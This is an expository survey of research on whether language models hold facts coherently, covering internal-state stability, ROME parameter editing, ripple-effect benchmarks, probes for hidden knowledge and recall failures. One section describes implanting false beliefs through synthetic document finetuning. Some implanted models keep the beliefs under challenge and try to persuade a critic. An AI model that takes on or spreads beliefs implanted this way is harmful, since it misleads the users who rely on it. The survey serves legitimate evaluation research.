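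For the capital of France, a result like this would show that the model uses an internal representation of the answer "Paris", but not that it connects Paris with France as its capital. The centroid for a city is an average over questions about birthplaces and company headquarters, so it contains little about how the model reached the answer. A model that recalls the capital and one that names the best-known city would probably end up near the same centroid. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to look earlier in the process, at the model's internal state for the word "France" and the information that later layers extract from it.

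### Correct answers with unstable states

If a model represents a fact coherently, we might expect its internal state to stay much the same when the wording changes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested this with 2,592 facts from 21 relations and 1,819 mathematical problems. Their 76,766 queries asked about each item in its original form and in versions that changed the wording, format, context or language. They gave these queries to 16 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Llama families.

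Their measure for individual items, *latent state stability*, uses the state just before the model begins its answer. The researchers first translate the states from different layers into a common form with the Jacobian lens. Asking in Italian may shift the states for every country in a similar way, so they estimate this common shift from other items and remove it. They then measure how far the state for France still is from its position under the original question, and divide by the typical distance between two different items in the same relation. The median of this ratio over the kinds of change, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, is the drift *D*. The score is

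stability = 1 / (1 + *D*)

A score of 1 means the state didn't move once the common shift was removed, and a score of 0.5 means it moved as far as the typical distance between two different items. Nine of the 16 models averaged less than 0.5 on the factual items, so their states typically moved further than that distance even after the correction.

The other measure, *knowledge topology stability*, applies to a whole relation. For example, when the question is in English, the state for France may be closer to the one for Belgium than to the one for Japan. The measure is the rank correlation between the distances under one condition and the same distances under another, so it shows how well such orderings are preserved. It is 1 if every distance keeps its place in the order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

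Shi and colleagues then took the items that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They left out one kind of change, such as a change of language, computed stability from the others, and checked accuracy on the one they had left out. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, items with stable states stayed correct 83.8 percent of the time, and items with unstable states 66.3 percent. For relations, the figures were 90.1 percent with stable orderings and 65.8 percent with unstable ones. The other models they show differed in the same direction.

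So a model's internal states can help predict which of its correct answers will stay correct when the question is reworded. But the study doesn't show that unstable states cause the later errors. Facts that appear often in training text may have more stable states and also be easier to retrieve, which could explain at least part of the link between unstable states and errors.

The measures also add little to what an evaluator can learn from the model's outputs. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict failures from outputs alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, adding both stability scores raised its performance from 0.599 to 0.615 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.715 to 0.733 for Qwen2.5-7B.

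Larger models did not always have more stable states. The table gives averages over facts and mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy | Latent state stability | Knowledge topology stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.784 | 0.545 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.811 | 0.480 | 0.855 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.895 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.755 | 0.532 | 0.868 |
| Llama 8B | 0.565 | 0.646 | 0.897 |
| Llama 70B | 0.778 | 0.666 | 0.912 |

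In the Qwen and OLMo families, the largest model was more accurate than the next largest but less stable on both measures. In the Llama family, accuracy and stability both rose with each increase in model size from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

These comparisons between models depend heavily on how the researchers process the states. When they ranked the models by latent state stability using the raw states instead of the translated ones, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.47 with the old one. For individual items, the correlation was 0.82, so comparing facts within one model is safer than comparing models.

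An intervention supports the choice of late layers. Shi and colleagues inserted the state from the original question into a changed version. In the last quarter of the layers, this produced the right answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when the state came from a different item in the same relation. Around the middle of the network, the rates were 38 and 36 percent. The late states carry information about the particular item, but as with Rana's moves, that information may just be the answer the model is about to give.

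### Whether a stable state is a coherent representation

A stable state can lead to a wrong answer, as Shi and colleagues point out. Gemma 3 1B solved about 2 percent of the mathematical problems, yet its internal states on those problems were more stable than those of Qwen2.5 32B, which solved 76 percent. Similarly, a model that always names a country's best-known city could have a very stable state for Turkey, close to "Istanbul" however the question is worded. Its state for France would be equally stable, and its answer, Paris, would be correct.

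An unstable state doesn't necessarily mean that the representation is incoherent either. A model that answers in Italian has to prepare "Parigi" instead of "Paris", whereas the capital of Spain is "Madrid" in both languages. Removing the shift common to all countries would not fully remove this difference. The state for France could therefore drift more than the state for Spain, even if the model holds both facts equally well.

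Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement partly overlaps with stability. They require a belief to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, so "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same result with its two halves reversed. But they also require logical consistency, for example between a statement and its denial, and neither stability measure tests this. Knowledge topology stability compares facts with each other, such as the capitals of France and Germany, but these facts neither imply nor contradict each other.

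The measures also use the model's state just before the answer, which can't show whether the model uses the same stored information each time. Separate components could handle open questions and multiple choice but produce nearly the same state at that point, so the measures would show stability despite the separation.

Stable geometry is therefore not the same as a coherent representation, though a very unstable state is a reason to test a correct answer further. A more direct test would extend the France-for-China swap to many wordings and to questions that depend on the capital. After the swap, a model with a coherent representation should name Beijing in every wording, deny that Shanghai is the capital, and leave out Beijing when planning a trip that avoids the capital. Its answers about Germany should stay the same.

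## Changing the stored fact and checking what else changes

Swapping France for China in a model's activations affects only one run. *Knowledge editing* instead changes the model's parameters, so its answer about one chosen fact is different in every later conversation.

Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". If one stored association supports all the model's answers about the French capital, the model should now answer "Lyon" however the question is worded, and deny that Paris is the capital. Its answers about Germany's capital and France's currency should stay the same. If the model had instead memorised separate sentences, the edit would change one of them and leave "Paris" in the rest.

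### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues proposed, based on causal tracing, that feed-forward networks in the middle layers store facts. To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact in one of those networks. The first half of the network turns a token's state into a list of numbers, which they treat as a *key* that identifies the subject. A matrix *W* then turns the key into a *value*, which they treat as what the model has learned about that subject.

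To move the French capital to Lyon, ROME would take three steps:

1. **Find the key for France.** Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "France", and average the keys at that word. Call the result *k*<sub>s</sub>.
2. **Find a value that produces Lyon.** Search for a value *v*<sub>new</sub> that makes the model complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" when it replaces the network's output at "France". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "France is a", so that France stays a country.
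3. **Write the pair into the matrix.** Replace *W* with

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + *Λ*(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>s</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

where *Λ* = (*v*<sub>new</sub> − *W* *k*<sub>s</sub>) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>s</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*<sub>s</sub>)

The matrix *C* summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying *W*<sub>new</sub> by the key for France, *k*<sub>s</sub>, gives exactly *v*<sub>new</sub>. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by *Λ* times (*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>s</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*. This shift is small if *k* has little in common with *k*<sub>s</sub>, so Germany's key should return almost the same value as before.

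In the best-known example, Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They computed the edit from a single statement, but the model also answered as if the tower were in Rome when asked how to get to it from Berlin. When asked about nearby sights, the model suggested places in Rome before it had mentioned the city.

A larger test used CounterFact, a collection built for it of 21,919 false facts that a model should rate as less probable than the true ones before any edit. The test measured *generalisation* with reworded prompts and *specificity* with prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other sights in Paris after an edit to the Eiffel Tower. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the last shows how often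 it gave the old answer the higher probability.

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with limits on how far parameters can move | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The limited form of training had roughly the effect we would expect from adding one memorised sentence. After the model was trained to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it wrote in response to one prompt that he had helped to develop vaccines, and in response to another that he had discovered radium. The model edited with ROME described him as working in medicine both times.

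These scores are somewhat generous, because a reworded prompt counts as a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. With ROME, the new answer was on average 98 percentage points more probable than the old one on the edited prompt, but only 63 points more probable on reworded prompts.

### Tacit knowledge, with reservations

Budding considers these results compelling but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. ROME's high generalisation and fairly high specificity are roughly what an edit to one shared process should produce.

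Budding points out that neither score was perfect. Some edits may have missed the shared process, or the network's processes may not be fully separate. Most of the shortfall in specificity existed before the edits, since the unedited model scored only 78.1 percent and ROME lowered this by less than three points. Budding also warns that a fact may be spread over several layers and that the evidence comes from early models.

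A more serious limitation is that the edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement in reverse, so changing both takes two edits. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the Eiffel Tower edit had an effect only when the prompt named the tower. The model responded to a prompt about Rome with the Colosseum, and it still placed the tower in Paris when the prompt was about Paris. Similarly, after an edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model still answered French when the prompt identified her only by one of her films.

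An edit to France's capital would probably have the same gap. The edited model might answer "Lyon" to every wording of the question that names France, but still answer "France" when asked which country has Paris as its capital. That would be enough to count as tacit knowledge relative to the wordings that name France, but not as a representation that the model uses whenever the fact matters.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

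If a successful edit replaces a stored fact, edits should work best where the model stores that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. For each fact and layer, it compared the strength of the causal-tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit at that layer.

The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. ROME achieved over 96 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last.

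Meng and colleagues had reported that edits worked best in the middle layers, where tracing effects also peaked, but they had averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared edit success with tracing effects for each fact and found that tracing a fact did not help to choose where to edit it. They found much the same when they tried erasing or strengthening facts. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in others, and write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Their experiments used short English prompts and two fairly small models, so larger models may behave differently.

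For every prompt that names France, the model computes an internal state at the word "France", and later layers use that state to produce the answer. An edit at that point can change the answers to all these prompts even if the model never stored the capital there. This weakens the case for tacit knowledge. The edit shows that the prompts share part of a computation, but they may not have depended on one stored fact before the edit. The same edit could perhaps override a model that had memorised several sentences about France separately.

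### Checking the consequences

Rewordings test only the edited fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for checking what else should change. One of their sample edits makes London the capital of France. The table uses Lyon instead, since it isn't already a capital, and gives ROME's average scores on GPT-2 for each kind of question.

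| Test | Example after the edit | Right answer | ROME's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | What is the capital of the French Republic? | Lyon | At least 87% |
| Logical consequence | Which country has Lyon as its capital? | France | 27% |
| Facts about the new answer | Which region is the capital of France in? | Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes | 38% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | What is the capital of the country where the Pont du Gard stands? | Lyon | 38% |
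| Other facts about the subject | What is the currency of France? | The euro | 38% |

A sixth test applies only to relations with several right answers, such as a person's siblings.

The last row of the table is perhaps the most worrying, because the edited model got most of these answers wrong even though the edit should not have changed them. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had the necessary facts beforehand. ROME's specificity score doesn't detect this damage because it covers the same property of other subjects, not other properties of the same subject.

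Edits to popular subjects were less likely to carry over to the logical consequences of the new fact. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts that need to change. France would be among the hardest subjects by this measure.

The models could infer many of the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues began each question with a sentence asking the model to imagine that the new fact was true, and didn't change the model's parameters. For popular subjects, LLaMA 7B's accuracy on logical consequences was 57 percent with this method, compared with 22 percent with ROME. Its accuracy on other facts about the subject was 78 percent, compared with 21 percent with ROME. Poor reasoning therefore can't explain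 all of ROME's failures.

If the consequences depended on separately memorised sentences, an edited model that fails a test should usually give the old answer, such as "Paris" for the question about the Pont du Gard. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME, and only 20 to 27 percent were old answers. In the rest, the model declined to answer or gave an answer that was neither old nor new. Most failures therefore look more like damage from the edit than like copies of the original fact that the edit didn't change.

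*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) tests edited models on questions that combine several facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 percent of such questions correctly, although it knew every fact involved. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3 percent of the new facts, but its accuracy on the combined questions fell to 7.4 percent.

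Letting the model write out its reasoning raised the score to 19.9 percent, about half of what the unedited model scored under the same conditions. So part of the problem was that the model could state the new fact but not reason from it without writing out the steps. The remaining gap suggests that the edits often failed even when the model could write out each step.

Researchers still use these tests in 2026. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately to show which part failed. It also distinguishes cases where the edited fact is the first step from cases where it is the second. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied 100 RippleEdits edits to newer models, including LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, and warns against comparing their scores directly. Between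 18 and 99 of the edits took effect, depending on the model and method, and only those were scored on their consequences.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Editors can also teach a model a false fact by training it on many documents that treat the fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with two other methods on 24 false facts, usually in Llama 3.3 70B:

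- **Prompting.** A system prompt tries to persuade the model that the fact is true. The researchers had Claude write 20 such prompts and used the most effective one for each fact.
- **Mechanistic editing.** AlphaEdit, a newer method that changes selected parameters as ROME does, inserts the fact as a series of single-sentence claims.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** The model trains on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

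Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, which gave all three methods supporting details and consequences to use. The researchers then tested three aspects of what they call *belief depth*.

*Generality* means using the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Prompted models and document-trained models usually answered as if the false fact were true, but mechanistically edited models mostly did not.

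*Robustness* means keeping the belief under scrutiny. The researchers told models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text containing the false fact, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

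To test *internal representation*, the researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. A fact passed if the probe labelled the implanted claim true and the original claim false. Prompting and document training both did well on this test, except with the most obviously false facts. But the prompted models had often abandoned the same beliefs when challenged, so an evaluator using only the probe would have overestimated how firmly the models held those beliefs.

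A stricter test used probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 subjects with no implanted fact, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The results of document training depended heavily on how plausible the false fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
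|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually kept | Missed every one |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually kept | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually kept | Detected |
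| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected |

The model that was taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A model may believe an implanted fact even if the stricter probe detects that the fact was implanted. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and they suspect that the probe partly detected traces of that wording. They also excluded ambiguous answers when scoring behaviour, so the belief rates cover only answers that clearly favoured one side.

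Their three tests of belief depth don't measure whether unrelated knowledge stays intact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that training a small Qwen model on documents about one false fact weakened its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a substance called orrenite, though its scores on three standard benchmarks of general ability hardly changed. An edit that passes all three tests of belief depth may therefore change more than the chosen fact.

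The same study also trained one model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the model answered as though the fact were true, without citing the prompt, 86 percent of the time, versus 9 percent for the original model. This is a sophisticated form of copying, because the fact was in the prompt and not in the parameters. The model's belief held up less well under pressure than one implanted by document training, which suggests that challenging an answer can help distinguish a copied fact from a stored one.

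### What a failed edit shows

Suppose an evaluator edits France's capital to Lyon, and the model says Lyon when asked directly but still leaves Paris out when asked to plan a trip that avoids the capital. The inconsistency may come from a poor edit, so it doesn't show that the model never had one coherent representation of the fact. Slocum and colleagues' mechanistic edits largely failed in the same 70-billion-parameter model that accepted many of the same facts from documents, so those failures are better evidence about the editing method than about the model.

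The model may also have stored the fact in several places. If it has separate components for open questions and multiple choice, an edit computed from "The capital of France is" could leave the multiple-choice components unchanged. That would be evidence against a single shared entry, but the model might still have used its copies consistently before the edit changed only one of them.

Some apparent failures may not be failures, because it is often unclear what should follow from a false fact. If Lyon is the capital of France, for example, it is unclear whether the president still lives in the Élysée Palace and whether the palace is still in Paris. Changing one triple doesn't settle these questions. The longer descriptions that Slocum and colleagues used can include the answers, but then the model learns those consequences directly, so getting them right is weaker evidence that it worked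 them out.

"Lyon is the capital of France" would probably count as an obvious falsehood, the kind that Slocum and colleagues found hardest to implant. If a model resists the claim, that could be evidence that it holds the original fact well, because the new claim conflicts with so much else it has learned. But the model could also resist because it has seen "The capital of France is Paris" very many times. A report that the French government moved to Lyon after the model's training data ended might be easier to implant, since the model could accept it and still hold that Paris used to be the capital.

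An edit that changes every answer that depends on the fact, and no others, is therefore much more informative than one that fails. To interpret a failure, an evaluator needs to know what the same edit does in a model whose way of storing facts is already known. One option is to train two copies of an open model on the capitals of invented countries, the first on a single repeated sentence per country and the second on texts that use each capital in varied ways. The evaluator checks that only the second copy can use the capitals in new tasks, then applies the same edit to both. If the edit spreads to the consequences only in the second copy, then its failure to spread in the case of France is some evidence against a coherent representation. If it fails to spread in both copies, the evaluator needs a better editing method before drawing any conclusion about France.

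## When a model holds a fact but answers wrongly

A wrong answer can also mislead an evaluator. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may have learned no link between Australia and Canberra, or it may have learned the link but failed to use it this time.

In the earlier examples with Bayes' rule, a wrong answer was strong evidence that a model didn't hold the fact, but those examples assumed a slip rate of only 2 percent. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could reproduce at least 95 percent of their facts when shown the text leading up to them, yet it failed to recall about 17 percent of these when asked directly. So suppose that the prior is 0.95, the slip 0.17 and the guess 0.05. After a wrong answer, the probability that the model holds the fact is

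0.95 × 0.17 / (0.95 × 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.77

With a slip of 2 percent, it would be 0.29. Current assistants almost never get the capital of France wrong, so the evidence on this question comes from facts they get wrong more often.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines knowledge by how a model ranks all the plausible answers. Its example is the triple (France, capital, Paris).

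The definition needs a set of wordings, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the capital of France?". It also needs some right answers, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and some plausible wrong ones, such as "London". A scoring method *S* gives each answer a number. For a question *q*, the score is the share of pairs in which the right answer *a* beats the wrong answer *b*:

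*K*<sub>*q*</sub> = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)) / (number of pairs)

The model's degree of knowledge, *K*, is the average of *K*<sub>*q*</sub> over the wordings. With two right answers and three wrong ones, each wording has six pairs:

| Wording | Answers from highest to lowest score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, the city of Paris, Lyon, Marseille, London | 6 of 6 |
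| Which city is the capital of France? | Paris, Lyon, the city of Paris, Marseille, London | 5 of 6 |

So *K* = (1 + 5/6)/2, or about 0.92. "Paris" came first both times, so an ordinary test would have given the model full marks. Gekhman and colleagues also use a strict version of the score, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order for every wording and 0 otherwise, so this model would get 0.

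A model that answers wrongly can also get partial credit under this definition. If it ranked "Lyon" first and the two right answers next, it would order four of the six pairs correctly and score 0.67. Ranking the answers at random would score 0.5 on average.

However, a high *K* doesn't rule out shortcuts. A model that prefers well-known cities would rank Paris above Lyon and Marseille in every wording. The result also depends on which wrong answers are used, since Paris outranks a small village more easily than it outranks Lyon.

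The scores can come from the model's outputs or from its internal states. Gekhman and colleagues tested three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and *P(True)*, the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked. Their internal score came from a probe. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal score ranks the answers better than every output score does, by a statistically reliable margin.

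### Right answers that the models never gave

The study covered about 1,700 questions and three open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them. If the sample did not include the reference answer, the researchers added it by hand.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. The probe's top answer was "Volvo Buses", which Gemma had not produced in 1,000 attempts.

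On average, the probe's *K* was 40 percent higher than the best output score's. For example, if the output score ordered half of the pairs correctly, the probe would order 70 percent correctly. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well for Llama. A model may therefore recognise a right answer that it rarely generates, and an evaluator can detect this without looking inside the model.

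On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. Sampling more answers helps little in such cases. The model's ordinary answers were correct 21.2 percent of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7 percent, and it would have reached 32.0 percent if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

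The researchers used only one wording per question to save computation, so they did not measure the average over wordings that their definition requires. They asked about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, but left out capitals because there are only about 200 of them and a model can guess them too easily.

### Whether the classifier finds the knowledge or supplies it

Unlike Rana's interventions, a probe does not change the model. But it is trained on labelled answers, so some of the knowledge it appears to find in the model might come from that training.

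The probe could not have supplied the tested facts itself, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed any that overlapped with the test. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so the probe had to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, not just easy questions from hard ones. It also cannot have learned merely to prefer likely answers, because it would then have given low ranks to answers that the model never generated.

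It may have learned something about how right answers look. In training, the right answers matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled with high randomness, which tends to produce odd text. A preference for tidy names would raise the ranking of the reference answers that the researchers added by hand. But it would not put the right author above other well-known authors, so it probably explains only part of the result.

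Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that an answer's appearance can reveal a lot about whether it is correct. They had small models write out the conclusions of logical arguments, then compared probes with a classifier that saw only ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format. The classifier did as well as the probes or better. These models often failed by writing fragments, though, which are much easier to detect from such features than the wrong person's name.

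In their main experiment, they asked models whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet its preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger when the conclusion was valid. This preference scored 0.887 at separating valid from invalid conclusions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a probe scored 0.964. Requiring a stronger preference before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008.

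A model that says yes to both Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia may still favour Canberra, so a plain yes or no is not enough to infer ignorance. But a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result of Gekhman and colleagues, because raising every candidate's score equally doesn't change the ranking.

A model has hidden knowledge only if the probe beats every possible output score, and researchers can test only a few, so a better output score might still close some of the gap. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares a claim's probability after a prompt describing factual statements with its probability after a prompt describing non-factual ones. In English, this method separated true from false claims with a score of 0.778, well above the 0.618 for the probability of answering "true". But comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false", which is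 closer to what Gekhman and colleagues used, scored 0.744, and over eight languages it did very slightly better than the new method.

A probe might also track what the model judges to be right instead of what is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested this with answers to mathematical problems and questions about film actors. Lu asked four models whether their own answers were right, then picked out right answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. Lu then took the direction in a model's activations that separated right from wrong answers in one subject and used it to rank these answers in the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

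A probe of this kind could rank Sydney above Canberra if the model were highly confident that Sydney is the capital. However, Lu's result concerns transfer to a new subject, whereas Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four relations. Their probe also beat P(True), which is roughly the model's own judgment of whether an answer is correct, so it can't simply have copied that judgment.

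"Sydney" may also be hard to detect as a mistake because it rests on a real association. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. Detection methods scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on such wrong answers from a Llama model.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict, from a model's state after reading a question, whether it would answer correctly. As a control that other studies could adopt, they compared these with classifiers that used a different model's states. The latter often did just as well, because the models agreed on about 80 percent of factual questions. On questions that only one model answered correctly, using a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5 percent for facts and none for mathematics. So some of the information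 is specific to the model, but the classifiers may mostly detect how hard a question is.

Together, the controls make it likely that the probe in the 2025 study found information the models held. The size of the gap is less certain, and nobody appears to have measured it for the largest models.

### Missing facts and failed recall

Calderon and colleagues studied this without using internal states. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could state it when shown the text leading up to the fact, and as *known* only if the model passed their direct and reversed questions without that text.

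GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they answered immediately, so most of their errors were failures of recall. Small models had encoded fewer of the facts. Gemma 3 1B had encoded 15 percent, compared with 77 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. It recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3 percent of those from the least visited. A wrong answer about the capital of Palau is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model lacks the fact, at least if the model is large.

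But "encoded" is a modest standard, because a model could meet it by continuing a memorised passage. The passage may also contain clues that narrow down the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. Whether a model holds a fact that it encodes but doesn't recall depends on what "holds" means. Its parameters can produce the right answer, but it lacks belief\* in Schwitzgebel's sense, because it doesn't consistently give that answer when asked.

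### Recovering a fact by reasoning

A model sometimes recalls a fact when it reasons in writing first, but misses it when it answers at once. The reason isn't obvious, because a question about a single fact has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studies why this happens, using Qwen3-32B and two versions of Gemini 2.5, whose reasoning can be switched on and off.

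Reasoning raised the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. This held for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases the share nearly doubled. But a hundred attempts give a model many chances to guess correctly, so the results for single answers are easier to interpret.

Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6 percent with no reasoning to 26.2 percent with the filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. Neither this filler nor the numbers from 1 to 300 that helped models with two-step questions contained any information.

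The content of the reasoning also helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put the listed facts in the prompt, leaving out the statement that gave the answer. The model still answered correctly, but when the prompt contained filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Recalling related facts seems to help the model retrieve the missing one.

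This is also risky because the model may invent some of the related facts. On the harder set of questions, 41.4 percent of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Difficult questions probably cause both kinds of error, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

Reasoning might also help a model make a better guess. A model that remembers that Sydney is not the capital of Australia could try Canberra next. Calderon and colleagues provide some evidence that reasoning helps mainly by improving recall. Reasoning let models built for it recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20 percent of those they had not encoded.

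Even models trained to reason may not reason well when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the scores of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, by about one point on two sets of factual questions but did not help with mathematics. An evaluator who gets a wrong answer should therefore try again with reasoning on, and perhaps explicitly ask the model to recall related facts, before concluding that it lacks the fact.

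### Models that deny what they can answer

A model may also say that it doesn't know. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) checked such statements by asking the model to answer each trivia question and, in a separate conversation, to say whether it knew the answer.

| Model | Right answers overall | Said it didn't know | Right answers among those | Wrong answers when it said it knew |
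|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 7% | 54% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 4% | 77% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 18% | 82% | 4% |

Out of 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would deny knowing the answer to 178 and then answer about 146 of those correctly. All three models correctly answered most of the questions they had said they couldn't answer.

The denials still carry some information. Claude was wrong on 18 percent of the questions it said it couldn't answer and on 4 percent of the others. Park and colleagues measure this sensitivity with

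*d*′ = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(hit rate) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says it knows when its answer is right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says so when its answer is wrong. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, and the score is the difference between the two positions. Claude's rates are about 84 and 53 percent, which convert to 1.01 and 0.06, for a score of 0.95. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.68. A model whose claims to know were unrelated to whether its answers were right would score 0, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate.

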